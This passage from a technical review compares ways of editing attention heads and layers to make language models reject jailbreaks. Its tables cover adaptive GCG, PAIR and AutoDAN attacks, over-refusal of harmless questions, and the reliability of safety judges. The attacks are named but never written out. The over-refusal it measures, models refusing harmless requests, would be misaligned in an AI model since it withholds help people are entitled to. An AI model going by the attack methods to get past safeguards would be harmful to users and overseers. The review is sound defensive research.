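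| 80% | 92.35 | 96.27 | 97.56 | 95.39 | 97.52 |
| 90% | 92.43 | 95.60 | 97.46 | 95.16 | 97.47 |
| 100% | 92.26 | 95.83 | 96.73 | 94.94 | 97.31 |

The rejection rate rises steeply as the share of heads scaled grows to 10 percent, peaks when 20 to 30 percent are scaled, and then slowly declines. Going from 1 to 20 percent of heads raises the rejection rate by 16.4 points, while the share of harmless prompts answered falls by 1.25 points. Beyond 10 percent of heads, that share stays between 97.2 and 97.7 percent, slightly below the unedited models' 99.1 percent.

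The decline is nothing like the collapse under fixed amplification. Even with every head scaled, AttentionSwitch rejects about 95 percent of attacks.

Overfitting could explain the decline. Scaling all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 132,000 trained values, five times as many as scaling 20 percent of them. With that many values, training can fit 15 harmful examples in ways that don't carry over to new attacks. More data should then reduce the decline, and the drop from the peak to scaling all heads did shrink, from 4.3 points with 30 examples to 2.6 with 120. If scaling that many heads were breaking the models, they would probably also answer fewer harmless prompts.

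Models differ widely around these averages when few heads are edited. With 30 examples, the standard error across the five models was 8.9 points when 1 percent of heads were edited, 1.9 at 20 percent and 3.9 at 100 percent. Editing more heads, up to about 20 percent, therefore makes the method more dependable across models as well as safer on average.

The sweep covers only attack rejection and harmless prompts. Obidov and colleagues report MMLU only at 20 percent, so nobody knows whether it holds steady at 50 or 100 percent or starts to drop just past 20.

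### Which parts of the method matter

The team also trained versions that lack one or both of the method's main features. In the sequential versions, they chose the heads before training the multipliers. In the fixed versions, they learned one constant multiplier for each head instead of computing it from the query. All four versions, including the full method, edit 20 percent of the heads and learn from 30 examples.

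| Selection | Multipliers | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | From the query | 96.58 | 97.68 |
| Sequential | From the query | 92.65 | 97.36 |
| Joint | Fixed | 82.87 | 97.60 |
| Sequential | Fixed | 80.78 | 97.32 |

Computing the multipliers from the query contributes far more than joint selection. It adds about 14 points when selection is joint and 12 when it is sequential, while joint selection adds at most 4. The gain varies by model. Fixed multipliers with joint selection reached 98.1 percent in Llama, close to the full method's 99.6 percent, but only 56.3 percent in OpenChat, where the full method reached 91.6 percent.

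Training query-based multipliers for heads chosen by ASGuard's procedure gave an average rejection rate of 94.7 percent. Scaling every head gave 92.3 percent, about the same as the sequential selection in the table. Choosing heads well helps, but query-based multipliers reach more than 92 percent whichever heads they scale.

The complete ASGuard method did much worse in the same tests, with average rejection of 79.5 percent after 30 examples and 85.6 percent after 120. ASGuard targets one kind of jailbreak, so a mixture of nine is a hard test for it. The comparison may also be unfair because Obidov and colleagues trained ASGuard's scaling vectors with a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Park and colleagues list rates of 0.05 or more. The higher rates would change the vectors much faster.

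Another test compared one multiplier per head with a separate multiplier for each number in the head's output. The two versions rejected almost the same share of attacks (96.6 and 96.2 percent), but the single-multiplier version answered more harmless prompts (97.7 percent compared with 95.9). In Gemma, that gap was 3.6 points. Only separate multipliers can change the direction of a head's contribution, and this did not improve safety.

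Lai and colleagues' results also support joint selection, in a different setting. They compared JoLA with LoFiT, which picks the heads first and then trains a vector to add to each. On MMLU-Pro with 200 training examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.0 percent unedited, 47.0 with JoLA and 27.8 with LoFiT. The methods differ in more than when they select heads, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint selection. In a more direct test, removing JoLA's gates made its results worse and less stable. Lai and colleagues suspect that some heads can be edited safely while edits to others disrupt the model.

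### Why 20 percent can cost less than 5

In tests by Chu and colleagues, scaling 5 percent of the heads in each group by a factor of two lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by almost 12 points. But AttentionSwitch changed 20 percent of the heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B with no measured loss in capability. No experiment has compared the two edits on the same model and benchmark, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference.

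One possibility is that AttentionSwitch changes many heads by only a little. The edited share counts a head whether its multiplier is 1.05 or 5. Write $\delta_i = \alpha_i - 1$ for the change to head $i$, and suppose again that the remainders have equal lengths and an average overlap of $\rho$, now the same for every pair. The rough rule for small edits becomes

$$\text{damage} \propto (1-\rho)\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \rho\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)^2 .$$

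This is the earlier rule if every $\delta_i$ is the same. Doubling 5 percent of the heads per group in a model with 1,024 heads gives up to 102 heads a $\delta$ of 1, so the first sum is at most 102. A set of 205 heads would need multipliers of about 1.7 or 0.3 to reach 102. With multipliers between 0.8 and 1.2, their sum would be at most about 8.

The second term adds another advantage. Fixed amplification makes every $\delta_i$ positive, while AttentionSwitch can also weaken heads, so positive and negative values of $\delta_i$ can cancel and reduce the damage from overlap between heads. But Obidov and colleagues don't report how large the learned multipliers are or how many fall below 1, so neither advantage is established.

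The harmless training examples are another likely reason. They push the multipliers towards values that preserve ordinary answers, whereas fixed amplification doesn't correct for side effects. ASGuard's result in Gemma fits this explanation. ASGuard was trained without harmless examples, and scaling nine heads lowered the MMLU score more than scaling a fifth of all heads did in any of AttentionSwitch's models. However, ASGuard also has no upper limit on the multipliers, scales each number separately, and stays active during the answer. Nobody has reported training AttentionSwitch without the harmless examples or with a different limit.

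Making the multipliers depend on the query mainly helps the model reject attacks. It could also let the edit leave harmless requests alone, but the tests don't support this as the reason the models keep answering them. With fixed multipliers on 20 percent of the heads, the models still answered 97.6 percent of harmless prompts. Limiting the edit to the prompt probably can't explain the stable MMLU scores either, because an exam question is itself a prompt and the edit is active while the model reads it.

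Part of the contrast may also come from what the two teams measured. Answering a harmless prompt is a much easier test than MMLU, since a helpful reply can count even if the model knows less than it did. DDPO, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, is an example from the same paper. It inserts a trained vector into the input of one layer. With 120 training examples, it left Llama-3.1-8B answering 96.8 percent of harmless prompts, but the model's MMLU score fell from 53.1 to 34.3. The flat column of harmless answers in the share sweep therefore doesn't show that the missing MMLU scores would also be flat, and the evidence that a wide edit preserves capability applies only to the 20 percent setting.

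## Head edits compared with other ways of strengthening refusals

Instead of editing heads, an operator can make a model refuse more reliably by adding a refusal vector to a whole layer, retraining the weights, or writing a stricter prompt. Comparing figures across papers is unreliable because teams use different attacks, judges and versions of the same exam, so the best evidence comes from tests that run several methods side by side. In those tests, some head edits do much better than edits to a whole layer and others do worse. How an edit changes each head seems to matter more than whether it is confined to heads.

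Most of these tests were run by teams introducing their own method. The teams chose which other methods to compare it with and how carefully to tune them, which tends to favour the new method.

### Dividing a steering vector among heads

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from the kind of vector that whole-layer steering uses and work out which parts of the model should carry it. For each layer, they take the average output of the attention part during refusals of harmful requests and subtract its average output during helpful replies to ordinary ones. Whole-layer steering adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's output at every token. Steer2Edit instead makes a single change to the weights of individual heads. If $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length one, the change to head $h$ is

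$$W_O^h \leftarrow W_O^h + \lambda_h\,\hat v\,\hat k_h^\top, \qquad \hat k_h = \frac{(W_O^h)^\top \hat v}{\lVert (W_O^h)^\top \hat v\rVert}.$$

If the head's original write is $w_h = s_h\hat v + u_h$, with $u_h$ as the remainder, the edit turns it into

$$w_h' = \left(1+\frac{\lambda_h}{\lVert (W_O^h)^\top \hat v\rVert}\right)s_h\,\hat v + u_h .$$

Steer2Edit changes only the refusal part of a head's output, whereas Chu and colleagues double the whole output, including the rest. If amplifying the rest causes most of the damage, Steer2Edit should reduce capability less for the same push towards refusal. It would still reduce capability somewhat, because a larger refusal part also disturbs the later layers.

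The size of each change depends on $g_h$, the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the head's average write:

$$\lambda_h = \mathrm{sign}(g_h)\,\frac{\max(|g_h|-a,\,0)}{b}.$$

Heads with a cosine between $-a$ and $a$ are unchanged, so $a$ determines what share of heads is edited, while $b$ scales the strength of the edits. With $a = 0.16$ and $b = 0.04$, the middle of the range the team searched for Llama-2-7B, a head with a cosine of 0.3 gets a $\lambda$ of 3.5, and one with a cosine of 0.15 is unchanged. Heads that push against refusal get a negative $\lambda$, which weakens that push. The method applies the same rule to MLP neurons, but in the best safety edits, a small number of heads, mostly in later layers, receive nearly all the change.

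Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with two other fine-grained edits on Llama-2-7B-chat. The method of Li and colleagues adds a vector to selected heads, and AUSteer multiplies selected individual numbers in the activations. In the table, safety is the average percentage of GCG and ADV-LLM prompts that the model refused. Utility is the average accuracy on grade-school mathematics, programming questions and commonsense questions.

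| Edit to Llama-2-7B | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Added vectors, 96 heads | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| Added vectors, 192 heads | 81.8 | 9.0 |
| AUSteer, 100 MLP units | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| AUSteer, 2,000 attention units | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

Steer2Edit made the model refuse 18 percentage points more of the attacks than added vectors did, at about the same utility. The edited model still lost a fifth of its original utility.

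The two rows for added vectors also show how steep the trade-off can become as the share of edited heads grows. Going from 96 to 192 heads (9 to 19 percent of the total) raised safety by 11 points and cut utility by two-thirds. The commonsense score fell to 11.5 percent, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing on five-option questions, so the edited model was probably failing to give valid answers.

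The comparison may be unfair to the other methods. Sun and colleagues tried added vectors at strengths of 5, 10, 15 and 25, and both settings they report use 5, the weakest. The AUSteer settings also use the lowest strength in their grid. Weaker edits might have kept more utility. For Steer2Edit, by contrast, the team searched a coarse grid and then narrowed the search around the best region. They also did not test Steer2Edit against fixed amplification, although Sun and Weng helped develop both.

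### Against a vector added to whole layers

Two other models allow a direct comparison with whole-layer steering. Each cell gives safety, then utility. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also accepts images, but these tests used only text.

| Edit | Llama-2-70B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 / 51.8 | 73.9 / 76.6 |
| Whole-layer steering, strength 0.5 | 74.3 / 50.4 | 85.4 / 76.0 |
| Whole-layer steering, strength 1 | 78.9 / 48.1 | 80.3 / 62.8 |
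| Whole-layer steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4 / 37.9 | not reported |
| Whole-layer steering, strength 2 | 57.7 / 23.0 | not reported |
| Steer2Edit | 97.0 / 35.7 | 98.2 / 76.0 |

The clearest evidence for the finer edit comes from Qwen. At identical utility, the model refused 98.2 percent of attacks with Steer2Edit and 85.4 percent with whole-layer steering.

The result for Llama-2-70B is harder to judge. Steer2Edit was much safer, but it lowered utility by 16 points and the mathematics score from 48.3 to 26.9 percent. Steering at a strength of 1 raised safety by 12 points and lowered utility by less than 4, which some operators would prefer. The team reports only one Steer2Edit setting for this model, so it isn't clear whether a weaker version would beat both.

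Safety also starts to fall once whole-layer steering passes a certain strength. It peaked at a strength of 0.5 in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama, and at 2 Llama was less safe than with no edit. So the collapse that Chu and colleagues found under strong amplification is not unique to head edits.

Sun and colleagues say in their summary that Steer2Edit was 17.2 percent better on safety than the strongest steering method at matched utility. But on Mistral-7B, adding one vector at a single layer, a third of the way up the network, reached a similar trade-off between safety and utility.

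Steer2Edit also caused less over-refusal than whole-layer steering for the safety it gained. Unedited Llama-2-7B refused 60.1 percent of a hard set of harmless OR-Bench questions. With Steer2Edit, it refused 66.4 percent and scored 88.1 for safety. With whole-layer steering, it scored 60.5 for safety when it refused about as many harmless questions, and raising that score to 80.1 increased harmless refusals to 76 percent.

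Two variants of the method help explain the advantage. Sun and colleagues replaced $\hat k_h$ with the average head output, so that the edit responded to typical input instead of the head's own refusal signal. Llama-2's safety score hardly changed, at 87.9, but its utility fell from 28.0 to 21.8. They then removed the threshold, so that the edit changed every component with any alignment. The model refused 0.05 percent of attacks and its utility was 6.3. The results support limiting both which inputs trigger an edit and how many components it changes.

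### Against fine-tuning on small datasets

Retraining is the usual way to make a model safer, but head editing is attractive largely because it needs little data. Obidov and colleagues trained AttentionSwitch and several other methods on the same 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. One of these methods updated all the model's weights. Another used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. They also compared AttentionSwitch with DDPO, which edits a whole layer by altering its input.

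Each cell gives the percentage of attacks rejected, the percentage of ordinary harmless prompts answered, and the MMLU score, all rounded.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-7B | OpenChat-3.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 99 / 53 | 62 / 99 / 49 | 43 / 99 / 64 |
| AttentionSwitch | 100 / 98 / 54 | 92 / 98 / 50 | 92 / 98 / 64 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 99 / 4 / 24 | 99 / 14 / 24 | 85 / 0 / 24 |
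| LoRA | 79 / 81 / 23 | 99 / 79 / 44 | 100 / 1 / 24 |
| DDPO | 97 / 98 / 43 | 97 / 83 / 49 | 90 / 94 / 64 |

Fine-tuning all the weights made all three models stop answering most harmless prompts and lowered their MMLU scores to the level of guessing. LoRA had the same effect on OpenChat. With LoRA, Vicuna-13B rejected every attack and scored a point higher on MMLU than it did with AttentionSwitch, but it answered only 81 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 95 percent with AttentionSwitch.

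Oddly, with four times as many examples (120), LoRA's MMLU score fell from 44 to 29 in DeepSeek and from 50 to 27 in Vicuna. More data should make training more stable, so the training settings were probably too aggressive. The fine-tuned models of Yin, Leong and colleagues and of Park and colleagues lost little or nothing on such exams, so fine-tuning doesn't have to cause such losses. The table does show that AttentionSwitch worked on a tiny dataset without careful adjustment for each model.

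The comparison with DDPO is closer. The two methods performed almost equally in OpenChat. With DDPO, DeepSeek refused more attacks but also many more harmless prompts, and most of that difference disappeared with 120 examples. Editing heads had a clear advantage in Llama, because DDPO lowered its MMLU score by 10 points.

Sun and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the same refusals they had used to compute their steering vectors. Updating all the weights made the models refuse more attacks but lowered utility sharply, especially in Mistral, because the models began to refuse harmless questions. A very small version of LoRA had little effect. The training data contained only refusals, so the over-refusal is unsurprising.

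### Editing weights throughout the model

A weight edit can also cover the entire model. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced Rank-One Safety Injection, which changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, in the attention parts and the MLPs alike:

$$W \leftarrow W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^\top .$$

Here $\hat s$ is a refusal direction computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $z$, $\bar w^\top z$ is the average of the entries of $Wz$, so the edit adds a vector along $\hat s$ whose size depends on that average. The formula doesn't link the average to harm, and the average could be negative on some inputs, so the case for the method rests on its results.

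The team tested nine chat models. The table shows four of them, before and after the edit.

| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | WildJailbreak success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 68.0 → 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 100 → 99.0 | 71.8 → 71.9 |
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 61.6 → 61.1 |
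| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 45.8 → 45.3 |

None of the nine models lost more than 0.6 points on MMLU, but the smallest answered 7 percent fewer harmless requests and lost 4.4 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

Abu Shairah and colleagues compare each edited model only with its original, so these figures can't be used to rank their method against a head edit. They do undermine the argument for editing heads on the grounds that changing the whole model must reduce capability. A small change to every layer can leave exam scores intact, whereas Chu and colleagues' edits, which amplify a small share of heads and, in some models, neurons, lowered MMLU scores by an average of 2.8 points across six models. But the two studies used different attacks, and three of the four models above still let through more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts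 after Rank-One Safety Injection.

Some methods edit less than a whole layer without selecting particular heads. According to Obidov and colleagues, Jailbreak Antidote pushes activations along a safety direction but changes only some of the vector's dimensions. The share of dimensions it changes can't be compared directly with the share of heads changed in a head edit.

Selecting individual heads can also help when refusals are strengthened through training. According to Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, most of the capability lost in safety training comes from updating a small group of "high-conflict" heads. Before training, they score each head on both how far the safety objective conflicts with general ability and how sensitive the model is to changes in that head. Leaving the high-conflict heads out of training greatly reduced the capability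 loss without weakening safety.

This matters for head editing because the usual rankings measure only how much a head contributes to refusal, so they can't screen out heads that other tasks depend on. Training and amplification change a head in different ways, so the heads that reduce capability most when trained may not be the ones that reduce it most when amplified. But an experimenter could test this by also measuring how much capability is lost when each head is edited, and skipping the heads with the largest losses.

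### When the aim is to refuse less

An edit meant to stop needless refusals can also weaken refusals of harmful requests. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. Its method changes the step that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. Engineers also call this step a head, but the method does not change any attention heads. The paper compares it with several methods, including SADI-Head, which scales selected attention heads according to the current input, and two whole-layer methods. One of these adds the average difference between good and bad replies, and the other rotates the activation towards the desired direction without changing its length.

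The team reports the share of harmless requests answered and the overall accuracy on a mixture of harmless and unsafe requests. Its figures imply that about three-quarters of the requests were harmless, which lets us estimate the share of unsafe requests each model refused. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests answered, then the approximate percentage of unsafe requests refused.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
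|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 / 71 | 63 / 73 | 91 / 68 |
| SADI-Head (attention heads) | 68 / 72 | 69 / 72 | 94 / 57 |
| Added vector (whole layer) | 70 / 68 | 61 / 75 | 99 / 43 |
| Rotation (whole layer) | 67 / 82 | 70 / 73 | 95 / 59 |
| HeadEdit (token scores) | 72 / 70 | 70 / 73 | 93 / 68 |

In Llama, the attention-head edit raised the score on harmless requests by 3 points and lowered the score on unsafe ones by about 12. The added vector caused a larger gain and a larger loss. Only HeadEdit improved Llama's answers to harmless requests without making it less likely to refuse unsafe ones.

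Confining the edit to heads brought no consistent benefit here. The whole-layer rotation did at least as well as SADI-Head on both measures in Gemma and Llama. With the rotation, Qwen answered harmless requests at a rate one point lower than with SADI-Head, but its refusal rate on unsafe requests was about 10 points higher.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, had the same side effect. It raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered to 99.5 percent, but it also raised the share of unsafe requests that Llama answered from 31.8 to 58.5 percent.

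A head edit can suppress useful behavior along with the behavior it targets. In a separate test, He and colleagues used SADI-Head to stop Llama from calling external tools when it didn't need them. The rate of needless calls fell from 100 to 5.8 percent, but the model also stopped making calls it did need, and its overall accuracy in deciding when to use a tool fell from 63.2 to 41.1 percent.

### A benchmark with no method to promote

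RealControlBench, the October 2026 benchmark from Cai and colleagues, compares existing methods, including ordinary prompting, several ways of adding vectors to a whole layer, and the head edits of Li and colleagues. It tests three models on five abilities: following simple instructions, deciding when to use a tool, solving mathematics problems, reasoning more briefly, and recognising unsafe actions.

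In the safety test, the model sees a task, the steps an AI agent has taken so far and the agent's proposed next command, and labels that command "safe" or "unsafe". The test doesn't involve refusing. Human experts supplied the correct labels. The team edited 48 heads at strengths of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and tried most of the whole-layer methods at three depths and five strengths. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, gives the score a model would get by always answering "safe".

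| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 34.7 | 33.8 |
| More detailed prompt | 46.9 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Vectors added to 48 heads | 37.2 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Best whole-layer method | 48.3 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| Always answering "safe" | 64.9 | 75.0 | 85.7 |

The head edits made no difference in Qwen and lowered accuracy slightly in the other two models. Whole-layer steering and a better prompt helped by similar amounts.

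These models called far too many commands unsafe. In tasks with a harmful goal, Qwen and Gemma labelled every command unsafe under every method, even harmless ones such as listing files. Their gains came entirely from ordinary tasks, where steering and prompting made them less suspicious. An edit that made a model more cautious, which is roughly what someone strengthening refusals wants, would lower its score on this test, so the results don't show that head edits are bad for safety.

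The benchmark also gives only one safety score per method, so it doesn't show how safety changed between strengths of 1 and 20. The team compared settings on the test examples themselves, so the scores for the methods that did well may be too high. The choice of heads could be another weakness, because the same selection procedure produced hundreds of tied probe scores in the instruction tests.

In Gemma, the head edits did raise the share of correct decisions about using a tool from 38.7 to 44.8 percent, about as much as the best added vector. Telling the model what to do raised it to 65.7 percent. Such prompting also averaged about 90 percent or more on the simple instructions, far above any internal edit.

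Any evaluation of a head edit should therefore include prompting as a baseline. Prompting may do less well against jailbreaks, because an attacker can write text designed to override an instruction but can't directly change an edit to the weights. RealControlBench doesn't test this, and neither do Sun and colleagues or Obidov and colleagues, who compare their methods only with others that change the model's weights or activations.

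## Harder tests of edited models

An edited model can have a high safety rate and a steady MMLU score and still be a poor assistant because it refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Chu and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 such questions from OR-Bench, counting refusals by matching keywords.

### Refusing harmless questions

The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model refused.

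| Model | Unedited | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 45.3 | +6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 69.4 | 64.2 | −5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | +16.7 |
| Guanaco-7B | 19.7 | 26.2 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 28.0 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.1 | 35.9 | +9.8 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that refusals stay well calibrated and that the edit sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Their figures offer little support for this conclusion. Refusals rose in five of the six models, by an average of 9.7 percentage points among those five. With 1,000 questions, none of the changes is likely to be due to chance. Mistral answered about a quarter fewer questions after the edit.

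A sharper boundary would mean more refusals of harmful requests without more refusals of harmless ones. But five of the six models already responded safely to at least 99 percent of undisguised harmful requests, leaving almost no room for improvement. On undisguised requests, the edit mostly made the models more inclined to refuse. The team has a better case on jailbreaks, where the safety gains are much larger than the rise in over-refusal. The team is also right that the edit doesn't cause blanket refusal, since every edited model except Llama-2 still answered more than half of the questions. Most of these edits amplify neurons as well as heads, so the heads may not account for the whole increase in refusals.

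The drop in Llama-2's refusal rate is surprising because its refusal heads respond 62 percent as strongly to harmless questions that look harmful as to harmful ones. The keyword count may explain this. If the team used the same broad keyword list as in its other tests, a helpful answer containing "However" counts as a refusal, and the edit could lower the rate just by changing the model's wording. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compares string matching with WildGuard on the same XSTest answers and finds different refusal rates. It warns that a fall in stock refusal openings can overstate the fall in refusals.

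Llama Guard would be a worse choice for this test. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless question is safe content, so a judge that checks only for harm will not flag it. In that paper's tests on Gemma models, Llama Guard usually detected less over-refusal than string matching did.

Obidov and colleagues used WildGuard, which labels refusals separately, to measure over-refusal on 250 XSTest questions that only sound harmful. The unedited models refused 8.6 percent on average. With AttentionSwitch, they refused 10.1 percent after training on 30 examples and 13.0 percent after training on 120. The extra examples raised attack rejection by 2.5 points and over-refusal by 2.9. With 120 examples, all five models refused more of these questions than their unedited versions did, by 3.6 to 6.4 points. The harmless training examples seem to have been ordinary instructions,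 which would teach a model little about questions like these.

Testing a model only on ordinary harmless prompts can fail to reveal over-refusal. When the team chose the heads before training the multipliers, the model answered almost the same share of ordinary prompts, but over-refusal was 14.4 percent instead of 10.1 percent.

These over-refusal rates depend heavily on the questions asked. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.6 percent of the XSTest questions here and 28.9 percent of OR-Bench's hard set in the tests by Park and colleagues. AttentionSwitch's lower percentages therefore don't show that it over-refuses less than fixed amplification.

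Edited models also have to be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit the edit. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes steering that acts only when a trigger fires. This steering added no over-refusal, while an always-on version led to 99 percent over-refusal in one hybrid model. But the paper calls this a weak test of the triggered version, because the trigger had been fitted not to fire on those same prompts.

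### Attacks rebuilt against the edited model

An edit may stop attacks built for the original model and still fail against new ones. Chu and colleagues therefore rebuilt the GCG attacks against each edited model and also ran PAIR and AutoDAN. The table shows each model's safety rates before and after the best version of the edit.

| Model | GCG, original attacks | GCG, rebuilt | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
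| Llama-3-8B | 72 → 99 | 77 → 98 | 94 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55 → 95 | 53 → 87 | 86 → 94 | 99 → 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 → 87 | 36 → 62 | 2 → 34 | 3 → 70 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 → 45 | 10 → 18 | 0 → 6 | 2 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 → 89 | 30 → 70 | 4 → 20 | 4 → 93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 → 100 | 53 → 89 | 48 → 94 | 82 → 100 |
| Average | 42 → 86 | 43 → 71 | 39 → 57 | 48 → 81 |

Rebuilding the attacks cut the average gain from about 44 points to 28. To the team's credit, its headline gain of 26.5 points comes from the rebuilt attacks. (The small difference is because another table in the paper gives Qwen3's rate as 83 instead of 89.)

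Results varied widely between models around these averages. Llama-3's rate was almost the same against the adapted attacks as against the original ones, while Mistral's was 25 points lower and Guanaco's was 27 points lower. PAIR still succeeded against Mistral, Guanaco and Qwen2.5 about two-thirds of the time or more. Fixed amplification seems to work best in models whose refusals were already fairly strong.

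Obidov and colleagues ran adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR against AttentionSwitch, which was trained on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. The figures are percentages of attacks rejected before and after the edit.

| Model | Adaptive GCG | Adaptive PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 → 98 | 71 → 78 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58 → 71 | 38 → 72 |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 35 → 88 | 30 → 75 |
| Vicuna-13B | 72 → 90 | 47 → 92 |
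| Gemma-3-27B | 91 → 97 | 58 → 89 |

Across both attacks, the models' average rejection rate was 85.23 percent with AttentionSwitch, 79.45 percent with DDPO, 65.70 percent with ASGuard and 59 percent with no defence. AttentionSwitch with the same kind of training had reached 96.4 percent on the nine fixed attacks. Part of that gap comes from the choice of attacks, because the unedited models also had a lower rejection rate on these two than on the nine together.

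Each figure comes from 235 prompts, so the standard error is up to 3.3 points. Llama's gain against PAIR is 6.8 points with a combined standard error of about 4, so the edit may have made no difference there. Most of the other gains are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### What a judge can and can't tell

An automatic judge receives only the request and the response. Llama Guard labels the exchange safe or unsafe. WildGuard labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026). Neither judge has a label for broken text, so the same garbled response can count as a success under one label and a failure under another.

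Checking for broken answers matters most for strong edits. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, added a refusal direction to the residual stream of five models and screened the answers for repetitive or meaningless text before judging them. At a strength equal to the natural gap between harmful and harmless prompts, Qwen3-14B refused 33 percent of harmless requests, and 2 percent of its answers were broken. At twice that strength, 91 percent were broken. Gemma-3-27B went from 1 percent broken answers to 91 percent when the strength rose by half. The team discarded any refusal rate where at least a quarter of the answers were broken, even though a judge would still have produced a rate for them.

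Another solution is to give the judge more labels. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish with harmful elements, and doesn't count evasive answers to harmful requests as refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* leaves incoherent answers out of its rates. But detecting incoherent answers isn't easy. In a pilot for that paper, an automatic check flagged six answers, none of which were among those a human annotator had called incoherent.

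Chu and colleagues had no such label. As in Guanaco, some of the safety gain they measured in Qwen2.5-7B probably didn't come from more refusals. Doubling only the refusal heads raised the model's safety rate against GCG but lowered the share of answers containing a refusal phrase from 28 to 22 percent.

The team also had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the answers to the rebuilt GCG attacks. The average gain was 22 points by Claude's ratings, from 46 to 68 percent, and 26.5 points by Llama Guard's. Every model improved under both judges, but the size of the gain sometimes differed a lot. For Qwen2.5, it was 27 points with Claude and 40 with Llama Guard.

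The team's blind human check also covered the unedited models, and Claude judged the same 100 answers.

| Judge | Unedited models, % safe | Edited models, % safe |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 | 94 |
| Llama Guard | 63 | 78 |
| Claude | 70 | 96 |

Llama Guard's safety score was 5 points below the human annotator's for the original models' answers and 16 points below for the edited models'. An edit can therefore change how often a judge is wrong, which distorts before-and-after comparisons. Here it made the edit look less effective than it was. The human check used only one annotator and perhaps 50 answers from each group. Because it counted incoherent answers as safe, it supports the claim that the models became less harmful, but not that they refused more.

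Agreement between two automatic judges is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests, most of which were disguised by attacks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges performed close to random guessing. Averaging their scores didn't help much, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

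That result is less worrying for ordinary safety rates than it sounds, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the many clear refusals that any judge would get right. But people considered 5,205 of the flagged answers, or 78 percent, harmless, which suggests that judges often overstate the success of attacks. They also counted instructions that wouldn't work as harmful if the model was trying to comply, whereas Chu and colleagues' annotator marked an answer unsafe only if someone could act on it.

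The difference in sampling may explain why Obidov and colleagues found 97 percent agreement between WildGuard and a human. They drew answers at random, so most were probably easy to classify. The check covered 30 of AttentionSwitch's answers to harmful prompts and found one disagreement, so the true error rate could be as high as 17 percent. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance and few compliant answers as refusals. If WildGuard made the same errors here, AttentionSwitch's reported rejection rates are slightly too low.

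### How much results vary between runs

Chu and colleagues ran each of their main safety tests once. To measure the noise, they repeated the GCG test five times per model with 100 prompts and different random seeds. The standard deviation of the safety rate was 4.8 points in unedited Mistral and 1.8 to 3.2 points in the other unedited models. It was at most 1.4 points in the edited models except Guanaco (3.6), since most of their safety rates were close to 100 percent and had little room to vary.

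If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With $s = 4.8$, two runs of the same model would differ by more than 13 points about one time in twenty. With a more typical $s$ of 2.7, that threshold is about 7.5 points. A gap between two settings that is smaller than the threshold is weak evidence that one is better.

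In the grid of shares and strengths, the standard setting came within 5 points of the best one in four of the six models, so the two could easily be tied. The best score is also likely to be partly due to chance, because it was the best of 27 noisy results.

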